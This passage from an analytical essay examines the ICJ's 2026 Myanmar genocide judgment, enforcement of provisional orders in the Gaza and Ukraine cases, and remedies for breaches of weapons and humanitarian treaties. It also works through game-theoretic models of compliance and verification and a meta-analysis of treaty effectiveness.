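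The dissent has some force. If about 10,000 people died, that was roughly one in eighty of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, and most of the others reached Bangladesh alive. Burning villages and giving the land to other communities are as consistent with expulsion as with genocide. The majority's best evidence is the attacks on people who were already leaving, because an army that only wants people gone has little reason to shoot them on the way out. The dissenters could reply that soldiers who wanted to punish the Rohingya might do the same.

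Critics outside the court have taken up the dissenters' concern. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this will not necessarily strengthen the convention's protections. Milanovic thinks reasonable lawyers can disagree, and notes that the dissenters include judges who sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. The main dispute was over what the facts proved, which matters for a treaty without inspectors. The UN investigators had supplied enough evidence for the judges to argue about intent.

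### The duties to prevent, punish and legislate

Myanmar's failure to prevent genocide concerned civilians from other communities who joined the security forces' attacks. Myanmar did nothing to stop them. A separate finding that it failed to prevent genocide by its soldiers would have added little, since a state that commits genocide has plainly not tried to prevent it.

Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's note, reports that the court drew on the due-diligence test from its 2007 judgment against Serbia, which considers what a state knew of the risk and how much it could influence the people involved. A state must not wait until a genocide is complete before acting. The test was easier to apply in Myanmar's case because the attackers were on its territory and working beside its troops.

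The 2026 finding did not displace the 2007 rule that a state is liable only if genocide or another listed act occurs. The court had already found that genocide took place, so it did not need to decide whether a state could be liable if none had occurred. The vote count suggests, though it does not prove, that the rule still matters. Failure to prevent drew the same nine votes as genocide itself, as one would expect if the judges who saw no proven genocide also saw nothing that Myanmar was liable for failing to prevent. The advisory opinion on climate change therefore remains the better authority for a claimant who wants to sue over a risk that never materialized.

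The duty to investigate starts much earlier, when there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related crime. The investigation must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial. Myanmar pointed to its commissions of inquiry, its military proceedings and a few prosecutions, and the court found them inadequate. The places it examined included Inn Din, where soldiers and villagers killed ten Rohingya men. A military court sentenced seven soldiers to ten years in prison, but they were free in less than a year, after less time in jail than the two Reuters journalists who had uncovered the killings.

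Eleven judges found a breach of the duty to punish, so at least two who did not consider genocide proved still held that Myanmar should have investigated and punished the suspected crimes. They probably did so because this duty has a lower threshold. A government cannot justify failing to investigate by saying the crime is unproven, because an investigation is meant to establish whether the crime happened.

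The duty to legislate under Article V does not depend on any killing. Fourteen of the 15 judges found that Myanmar had not passed the necessary laws, although it had been a party for 70 years. Another party could have sued over this long before 2017, without investigators or any finding about intent.

### Lost evidence and the incitement claim

The duty to preserve evidence came from the court's 2020 order. Myanmar reported to the court that it had kept the evidence, but the judges found that it had not complied. The order gave the judges an obligation they could enforce in the final judgment, but it could not restore the lost evidence. An inspector in the country might have noticed the problem years earlier.

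The Gambia lost its claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. But the court found that the military had organised a network on Facebook that presented the Rohingya as a threat and encouraged hostility towards them, and it used this evidence in deciding what the military intended. Evidence of hatred can therefore help to show a state's intent even when it does not prove incitement.

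### What Myanmar must now do

The court ordered Myanmar to stop its continuing breaches, which include its failure to pass the required legislation and to investigate and punish. Myanmar must also give assurances that it will not repeat the violations, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and give back or replace their property. Where these measures cannot repair the harm, it must pay compensation.

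The Gambia could ask for all this although it had not been injured. The 2022 ruling had established that an uninjured state may sue, and the 2026 judgment added that such a state may seek reparation for the victims. Without the second rule, the Rohingya would have depended on Myanmar, their own government, to seek reparation for them.

Myanmar has until November 2028, two years, to report on the restitution it has made and the compensation it proposes. The court set no amount, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), and kept that question for a later phase. The case therefore remains open, and The Gambia can come back to it. But Myanmar itself will give the first account of what it has done, and no inspector will check how many families have returned. The day after the judgment, a spokeswoman for Myanmar's president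 called it unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026).

### Weapons treaties without a court clause

The Biological Weapons Convention and ENMOD have no clause like Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. The reasoning on standing could well apply to them, since every party has an interest in nobody making biological weapons. But that interest does not give the court jurisdiction over a state that has not consented to it.

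A claimant would have to find that consent somewhere else. About 70 states have made general declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction, often with exceptions for military matters. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force. Two states can also agree to send a particular dispute to the court, though a government with a secret weapons programme is unlikely to agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but it too lets parties take a dispute to the court only by mutual consent.

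The Marshall Islands' lawsuits show how hard it can be to bring a breach to court. In 2014 the country, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed its claims. The judges split 8 to 8 in the case against Britain, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note in October 2019, before suing it, which helped establish that a dispute already existed.

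A court clause would also help states that face false accusations. Russia claimed that Ukraine had committed genocide in its eastern regions, and Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice to rule on the claim in order to clear its name. In February 2024 the court held that it could decide the question under Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Ukraine has no similar way to answer Russia's charge about germ weapons, which has remained unresolved since the Security Council considered it in 2022.

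Even with such a clause, proving a secret weapons programme would be difficult. As with genocide, the court would have to establish the state's purpose. If judges applied the test they used for Myanmar, a government could defend itself by showing that vaccine production was also a reasonable explanation for its fermenters. The court could draw inferences if the government refused to open its records, but it would first need some independent evidence, perhaps from a defector or an intelligence agency. It would be far easier to prove that the state had never passed the laws required by Article IV.

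## What follows a breach

A state that breaks one of these treaties can face anything from a critical judgment to an invasion. The International Court of Justice has no police, and the treaties set up no body that can impose penalties, so almost every consequence depends on other governments. The table lists the consequences from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | Who decides | Main legal limit | Who can block it |
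|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | A court, a meeting of the parties, a UN body or a single government | A court needs jurisdiction; a government can accuse freely | Any party, including the accused, where a meeting decides by consensus |
| Provisional order | The International Court of Justice | Plausible rights, and an imminent risk of irreparable harm | Nobody, if the court appears to have jurisdiction |
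| Reparation | A court, or the states by agreement | Proof that the breach caused the loss | Nobody can veto an award, but the violator may not pay |
| Countermeasures and sanctions | Each state for itself | Proportionate, reversible where possible, no force | Nobody |
| Suspension of the treaty | The other parties together, or in some cases one alone | Only for a material breach, and not for humanitarian protections | Any other party can block a joint suspension |
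| Security Council measures | Nine of the 15 members | A threat to peace, or a judgment the loser has not obeyed | Each of the five permanent members |
| Force | The Security Council, or a state under attack | The UN Charter's ban on force | Each permanent member can veto authorisation, but not self-defence |

A public finding that a government has breached a treaty does some damage to its reputation and gives other governments a reason to take stronger action. The US State Department publishes a yearly report naming countries it thinks are breaking arms control treaties, and those countries usually dismiss the accusations as political. A court's judgment is harder for them to dismiss, but it takes years to obtain.

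### Provisional orders without an enforcer

A provisional order tells a state what it must do while a case is pending. It can come within weeks, but it does not decide whether the state has broken the treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 2001 that such orders are binding, in a case about two German brothers whom the United States had executed.

South Africa sued Israel at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack of 7 October. The court issued three sets of orders between January and May 2024. The orders require Israel to prevent genocidal acts, let in aid, preserve evidence and admit UN investigators, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ sets next phase of South Africa’s Gaza genocide case* (2026). Israel denies genocide and says its aim has always been to destroy the military and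 governing capabilities of Hamas and other armed groups. Before the first orders, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that nobody would stop Israel, "not The Hague" (The Journal, 2024).

The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case* concludes that the orders did little to halt the attacks or get aid into Gaza. In its third order, the court noted that the humanitarian situation had worsened since the first two. By June 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 72,942 Palestinians killed since October 2023. Nobody can know how the war would have gone without the orders, and the court has not yet ruled on whether Israel obeyed them. In August 2026, South Africa filed a further submission alleging non-compliance (Jeles, 2026, *South Africa submits filing to ICJ over Israel’s non-compliance with its rulings*).

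The orders will have to serve for a long time. Israel's written defence was due in July 2025, but Israel asked for six more months, citing problems with South Africa's evidence (International Court of Justice, 2025), and filed in March 2026. The court then gave South Africa until 22 November 2027 to reply and Israel until 22 May 2029 to answer, and it has set no date for hearings. South Africa had asked for this second round of pleadings. Israel called the round unnecessary but wanted equal time if it went ahead, according to JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa’s genocide case*. Israel's Foreign Ministry said the request undercut South Africa's claims of urgency. South Africa's presidency blamed Israel for objecting to the court's jurisdiction more than a year late, according to allAfrica's *Presidency Notes Latest ICJ Order in South Africa's Genocide Case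 Against Israel*.

States have complied with the substance of about half of the court's provisional orders across all cases since 2001, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* reports the same figure and finds that the rate is falling. This average combines very different orders, since keeping documents is far easier for a government than stopping a war. Völkerrechtsblog counts Israel, Russia and Myanmar, the respondents in the recent genocide cases, among the states that did not comply. The rate for the gravest cases is therefore probably well below half.

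States have obeyed every order to send the court a report on their compliance, but Myanmar falsely reported that it was preserving evidence. The court did not publish Myanmar's reports, almost 1,600 pages in total, until January 2026. Under a rule in force since February 2026, it must publish such reports unless a party objects and the court upholds the objection. This is an improvement for a treaty without inspectors, because refugees, journalists and other governments can now compare a state's claims with what they know.

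Provisional orders may also influence governments outside the case. After the court has warned of "real and imminent" harm, an arms supplier can hardly claim it knew of no serious risk. The supplier could still reply that a risk to plausible rights is not the same as a serious risk of genocide.

### Reparation

Proof of causation is the main legal obstacle to reparation, and it is why Serbia paid Bosnia nothing. Reparation can also take many years. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for the damage its army had done there, 17 years after finding Uganda responsible. Uganda began paying on schedule. In 1949 the court awarded Britain compensation from Albania for mine damage to British warships, but Albania did not settle until the 1990s.

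The Security Council can collect far more. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and used it to pay victims $52.4 billion, finishing in 2022. Iraq had just lost a war, and no permanent member protected it.

### Sanctions by individual states

A government can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as freezing another state's central bank reserves, that the law excuses as a response to an earlier breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the state taking the countermeasure must first call on the violator to stop. The measure must be proportionate and must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

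The articles clearly allow an injured state to take countermeasures, but they leave open whether other states may do so. This gap matters because a government that kills its own citizens or secretly grows anthrax may not have injured any particular state. In practice, states have probably gone further than the text. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves, although Russia had attacked none of them.

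No one can veto such sanctions, but they work only if the states imposing them matter to the target's economy. The Gambia, for example, could win a judgment against Myanmar but could hardly hurt it by cutting off trade.

### Why suspending the treaty is a poor penalty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how parties may respond to a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty may, if they all agree, suspend or end it in their relations with the violator. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the violator alone. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, and lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. But if a treaty is "of a humanitarian character", these rights do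 not extend to its provisions that protect people.

Suspension suits a trade agreement because the violator loses the low tariffs it wanted. Suspending the Genocide Convention would instead remove protection from potential victims, most of whom had no part in the breach. The humanitarian exception very probably rules that out.

The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to classify. As a disarmament treaty, it seems to fall under the rule that lets any party suspend its obligations, but the promise "never under any circumstances" to make germ weapons suggests that parties may not do so. Even if suspension were lawful, the injured party would gain only the freedom to make such weapons itself. The threat of suspension might deter a government that fears an arms race, but carrying it out after a breach would add a second arsenal, and an epidemic from either one could spread to countries that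 kept their promises.

A better penalty is to withdraw the privileges of membership and leave the prohibition in place. In April 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote, after inspectors concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have fewer privileges to lose, since it has no organisation in which they could hold office or vote on a budget.

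### Article 94 and the veto

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member promises to comply with the court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If one side does not obey a judgment, the other may go to the Security Council. The Council may act "if it deems necessary" but has no duty to, and it has never imposed enforcement measures under this article. Judge Julia Sebutinde describes enforcement as a political process and believes the Council will not step in unless the breach is grave enough to threaten international peace.

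The Security Council needs nine votes and no veto to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. A permanent member that loses a case can vote on enforcement against itself, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only on some decisions about peaceful settlement. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and 11 members voted in favour, but the United States vetoed the resolution and never paid reparations.

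Permanent members of the Security Council can also use the veto to protect their allies. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria, even though a joint UN and OPCW investigation had found the Syrian government responsible for chemical attacks.

It is unclear whether Article 94 lets the Council enforce provisional orders, because the enforcement clause mentions only a "judgment". Verfassungsblog's *Giving Covenants Swords* (2024) sets out the scholarly dispute and argues that it need not matter, because the Council can use Chapter VII of the Charter instead if it sees a threat to peace. In May 2024, South Africa asked the Council to act on the Gaza orders and submitted a 120-page file on Israel's conduct. The article attributes the Council's paralysis to American influence, but notes that the United States had let several resolutions on Gaza pass. A permanent member's protection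 of an ally can therefore weaken, though it will almost certainly keep protecting itself.

Bosnia is the precedent for the Chapter VII route. On 16 April 1993, eight days after the court ordered Yugoslavia to prevent genocide, Bosnia asked the Council for help. The Council noted the order in Resolution 819 and made binding demands on the Bosnian Serb forces, over whom the court had no power. The resolution also declared Srebrenica a safe area, but the UN had not sent enough troops to defend it when the Bosnian Serb army attacked in 1995.

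No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, and in March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. But its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and Russia ignored this one.

### Whether a duty to prevent permits invasion

The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Some governments and lawyers have argued for another exception when a massacre is under way and a veto blocks the Council. NATO bombed Yugoslavia on that basis in 1999 to stop attacks on Kosovo Albanians, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. The case for such an exception is strongest when thousands of people would die because of a delay. Opponents object that the state that wants to invade would also decide whether the facts justify an invasion.

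Critics have a clear example in Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia said its purpose was to protect people from "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime" (quoted in International Court of Justice, 2024). Ukraine sued two days later, asking the court to rule that Ukraine had not committed genocide and that Russia had broken the Genocide Convention by invading on a false claim.

In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued the war. According to Good Authority, the presiding judge, Joan Donoghue, said the court had seen no evidence supporting Russia's allegation.

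In February 2024 the International Court of Justice (2024) agreed, by 15 votes to 1, to decide whether there is credible evidence for the genocide charge. It declined, by 12 votes to 4, to rule on whether Russia's invasion and its recognition of two breakaway republics violated the convention.

The majority reasoned that the convention obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, and that a state does not fail to prevent genocide by falsely claiming that one is taking place. Good faith governs how a state carries out its obligations but does not create new ones. Ukraine also relied on Bosnia v. Serbia, which requires states to stay within international law when they act to prevent genocide. The judges confirmed this limit but said that it did not make the rules on the use of force part of the convention.

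The duty to prevent therefore does not permit an invasion, but invading in its name does not in itself breach the Genocide Convention. The victim has to rely on the UN Charter, and the court had no jurisdiction over Charter claims against Russia. This reading of the Convention fits its text, but it leaves the court unable to remedy a serious abuse of the treaty. Drafters of a new agreement could close this gap by forbidding the use of force in the agreement's name and giving a court jurisdiction over disputes about such force.

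*International Court of Justice rules that Russia must answer*, by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG, argues that the court's 2022 order remains in force because part of the case survived. This is open to doubt, since the order protected Ukraine from military action based on the genocide claim, and the court later found it could not judge that action.

The surviving part of the case grew in December 2025, when the court admitted eight Russian counter-claims by 11 votes to 4, according to Solomakha (2026). Russia must now prove its accusation with "fully conclusive" evidence, as Opinio Juris' *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order* (2026) explains. This should make the accusation harder to sustain in court than it was in a speech. Ukraine's next pleading is due by 7 December 2026 and Russia's by 7 December 2027, according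 to Ukrinform's *Genocide case*, so a judgment before 2028 is unlikely.

### Iraq and the limits of inspection

Without inspectors, a government can use an accusation as a pretext for war, and outsiders have little evidence to check the accusation against. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying a soil sample linked it to nerve agents. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. Later reporting cast serious doubt on the evidence.

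The danger remains even with verification, as it did in Iraq in 2003. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it a final chance to comply. UN inspectors returned after four years away and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of banned agents. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix said that the remaining disarmament work would take months.

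The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. They had failed to win the nine votes needed for a new resolution and expected a French veto, so they argued that Iraq's breach had revived a 1990 authorisation to use force over Kuwait. Most international lawyers rejected the argument, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the war illegal.

The inspectors could not stop a permanent member that had decided to fight. International observers had worked in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and had reported no genocide, but they did not stop Russia either. In Iraq, though, many of the mistaken beliefs had hardened during the four years without inspections, and the inspectors were correcting some of them when the war began. Their findings also helped undecided governments. Mexico and Chile, both then on the Council, resisted strong American pressure to support the war and could point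 to inspections still under way.

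## Why states might comply when no one checks

The penalties for breaking these treaties are uncertain and often slow, but most states seem to keep their promises. Only a handful of the Biological Weapons Convention's 190 parties have faced a well-supported accusation of making germ weapons. Some governments may comply because they would lose more by getting caught than they could gain by cheating. Others may not want what the treaty forbids. A small model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do, helps separate these two motives.

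### A model of the temptation to cheat

Two states promise each other not to build a weapon. In each period, say a year, in which both keep the promise, each receives a benefit b, such as money saved and a lower risk of attack. A state that cheats receives an extra gain g in that period. At the end of the period, the other state discovers the cheating with probability p. If it does, cooperation ends for good and both states receive 0 from then on. Governments care less about the future than the present, so a payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

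A state that always complies receives b now, δb in the next period, δ²b in the one after, and so on. Everything after the current period adds up to δb/(1 − δ), and this is what a cheater puts at risk. It gains g for certain and loses δb/(1 − δ) with probability p, so it complies if

g ≤ b·δp/(1 − δ)

This calculation assumes that the state cheats once and goes back to complying if nobody notices. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every period, because it faces the same choice again each time it escapes detection.

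If a state gains 10 from each period of cooperation (b = 10) and its discount factor δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 90 to it. With a 0.05 chance of detection, the treaty holds only when the gain from cheating is 4.5 or less, under half of what the state gets from one period of cooperation. With a 0.5 chance, the treaty holds when the gain is as high as 45. A state that cheats every period will be caught after about 20 periods on average in the first case and about two in the second.

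The result depends heavily on patience. A government that expects to lose power soon may care little about what happens in ten years. If δ falls to 0.5, future cooperation is worth only 10, and even the certainty of being caught cannot deter a state that would gain more than 10 by cheating.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, nobody accuses an honest state. In practice, accusers make mistakes, as the United States probably did over yellow rain in South-East Asia. If an honest state faces a false alarm with probability f in each period, and a false alarm ends cooperation, the limit on g falls to bδ(p − f)/(1 − δ + δf). False alarms shorten the cooperation a state can expect and narrow the difference between how honest states and cheats fare. If both face accusations equally often, the threat of punishment gives no reason to comply.

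The model also assumes that the other state always carries out its threat to end cooperation, even though it would lose its own benefit b. After a breach, an innocent government may prefer to complain quietly and save what remains of the treaty. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If governments punish only one detected breach in five, the deterrent is a fifth as strong as the model assumes.

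The table gives the largest gain from cheating that the treaty can withstand. Throughout, b = 10, and δ = 0.9 except in the third column.

| Chance of detection | Basic model | Impatient government (δ = 0.5) | False alarm in 2% of periods | One detected breach in five punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 36.6 | 9 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 74.7 | 18 |

A decisive first advantage causes a different problem, because a state that wins it no longer needs to fear punishment. Suppose one period of secret work has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon that would give its owner a payoff of 20 in every later period, whatever anyone else does. Even if cheating for one period brings no immediate gain, it is worth about 105 when the chance of detection is 5 per cent, compared with 100 for complying. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent lowers the value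 of cheating to 68.5. But if the work has more than a one in three chance of success, cheating is still worth more than complying, even at that higher chance of detection. The same fear of a rival's sudden lead comes up in debates about frontier AI.

The model fits the Genocide Convention poorly, because b has to come from what other states do. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, parties to human rights treaties do not exchange benefits as trading partners do. A government that persecutes a minority loses nothing directly if a distant state stops protecting its own minorities.

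### Reasons that do not depend on getting caught

If a weapon is useless, g is zero or negative and the state complies whatever the chance of detection. Germ weapons have often seemed useless to generals. Britain tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. An army gains little by contaminating land it wants to occupy for decades afterward. Techniques for changing the weather are even less predictable. But this reason to comply lasts only as long as the technology works poorly. A government that gave up germ weapons because they were clumsy might reconsider if its scientists could make one that spread predictably or spared its own population.

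Fear of retaliation in kind can deter a state from using a weapon, because the victim will usually notice an attack without inspectors. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe held large stocks of poison gas and did not use it on the battlefield. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol, but Italy used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind. The comparison suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more than the treaty promise. However, this fear gives states no reason to stop building weapons, and may encourage them to keep some in reserve.

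A ban in national law makes a secret programme harder to run, because a minister who wants germ weapons needs officials who will break the law, money that parliament will not trace, and scientists who will stay silent. Professional norms can have a similar effect. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Laboratories appear to have complied until scientists agreed safety rules at a conference the next year, although nobody had the power to inspect or punish them. These restraints are weakest where a government controls the courts and the press. Professional norms can also fail, as they did when Wouter Basson, a cardiologist, ran apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme.

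Reputation depends on detection more than the other reasons do, since a government loses no trust over a breach that nobody suspects. But a loss of trust can extend the punishment well beyond the treaty. A state caught making germ weapons may find it harder to negotiate over trade or borders, because other governments have seen it break a promise. If this added 30 to the loss from exposure in the example, a 5 per cent chance of detection would deter gains of up to 6 instead of 4.5. Rumours can also do some damage, so a government may avoid activities that merely look suspicious.

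### Incapacity or easy promises

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former US Air Force official, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate texts that suit their interests, and following the agreed rule saves them from reconsidering the question every time. Chayes and Chayes attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or trained officials, and the time that large social changes take. On this view, the other parties should usually respond by clarifying the rules, pressing for information, settling disputes, and helping weak governments carry out their duties, rather than by imposing sanctions.

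In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom did not dispute that compliance was generally high, but suspected that many treaties required little more than states would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it requires states to change their behavior. A deeper treaty requires a state to give up something it wants, which makes cheating more attractive, so the parties need a stronger threat to deter it. High compliance without enforcement may therefore show only that the treaty was easy to comply with.

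Their argument corresponds to a small gain from cheating, g, in the model. If a treaty with almost no detection has a good compliance record, either its parties had little to gain from cheating or some of them cheated unnoticed. Observers cannot tell which from the record alone. This is a particular problem for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose apparent compliance rate is partly due to the lack of checking.

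Missing laws fit Chayes and Chayes's account fairly well. Many of the 27 states without adequate information on record under the chemical treaty probably have small ministries and no interest in chemical weapons. A model statute and a visiting lawyer may help these states more than a threat would. Senegal's delay in trying Hissène Habré is a mixed case. Senegal lacked money for a trial, but it passed the necessary law only after years of outside pressure.

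Unclear rules and limited capacity are poor explanations for secret weapons programmes. The Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, understood what it banned, and had more scientific capacity than most other parties. They chose to breach it, and technical assistance would not have changed that. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore better explain the breaches that could kill the most people, though they may have underrated how much routine compliance depends on competent administration.

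Finding out what a treaty itself changed is harder, because states choose which treaties to join. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for imports and other current transactions tended to keep it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rule had mostly attracted states that were ready to comply and had changed little. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputes her statistical method and argues that a treaty can select willing states and still constrain them afterwards. That is plausible for monetary rules, where researchers can observe each government's behavior every year, but there are no comparable data for germ weapons.

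The cooperative approach also needs reliable information, because nobody can help a government with a problem it hides. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, an article on the 2025 pandemic agreement, argues that even non-binding agreements have effective ways to secure compliance. It also notes that critics routinely question the annual self-assessments under the World Health Organization's existing rules, because governments can manipulate them.

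### When monitoring is itself a danger

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse inspections that would help detect cheating, even when they do not intend to cheat. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn where its defences are weak. The inspected state has to trust that its rival will not use that knowledge in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

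Their formal model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Unlike the simple model, it allows secret arming to succeed and change the balance of power. The state that might arm keeps an agreement without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the temptation to arm. Arming costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. A state can expect W once it is armed, or V if the agreement collapses before then. On the left side, S is the total value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying. A cheater loses the reward if its effort succeeds, since the new weapons then become known, or if the effort fails and the rival notices it, which happens with probability τ.

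Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, so every agreement needs some minimum level of it. A state can provide that monitoring by opening up to inspectors, but this may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. If the inspected state opens up too much, the watching state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is less than the most the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal.

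States can still agree without inspectors if their own intelligence is good enough, given how tempting it is to cheat. The clearest example is the limits on large warships in the Washington and London treaties between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the great powers relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. They reached no similar agreement on armies or aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military aircraft. Britain also refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

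During the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers count missiles in fixed silos without entering each other's territory, which helped them agree on limits in the early 1970s. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty banning those missiles used narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

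The trade-off was worse in Iraq. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after his weapons programmes had stopped because he feared a coup. His presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The agency that had concealed the programmes also protected him. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so his fear was reasonable. Officials in Washington read the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is probably too strong, since the invasion went ahead while inspectors were at work.

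Germ weapons seem close to the worst case in this theory, since they are easy to hide and checking for them would mean entering vaccine plants and defence laboratories. A total ban also needs closer monitoring than a limit of, say, a hundred weapons, because the first few weapons change the balance most. The theory would therefore predict an agreement only if the parties had little wish to cheat, which is roughly what American and British officials believed about themselves by 1972. The Soviet government signed the same treaty and cheated, so the superpowers had no deal in the theory's sense, which requires that neither side arms.

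The Chemical Weapons Convention is some evidence that secrecy need not prevent inspection, since states accepted inspectors at chemical plants, which also hold commercial secrets and can serve military ends. During short-notice inspections, a state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much the inspectors see. A trusted third party can also ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy if it reports only whether the state has complied. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) recognises the espionage problem but examines the earlier question of why adversaries decide to negotiate at all. Some governments may also cite secrecy to avoid admitting that they want the weapon, and historians can seldom rule that out.

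### What the studies of many treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides a much broader test. It applied methods from medicine to international law, gathering existing statistical studies of treaties involving more than two countries. According to project leader Steven Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 reported enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The team analysed 53 treaties in all.

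The team found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some results suggested harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

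Hoffman and colleagues then compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement meant the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Trade treaties worked with or without it. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman give financial penalties and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of sanctions, and conclude that new treaties outside trade are unlikely to be worth the effort without such penalties.

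The finding on oversight is compatible with the repeated game, even though detection is essential there. The threat in that game is the chance of detection multiplied by the loss that follows. If the loss is close to zero, doubling the chance of detection barely increases the threat. Inspectors who report to a body that never acts could therefore make little difference to a state determined to cheat.

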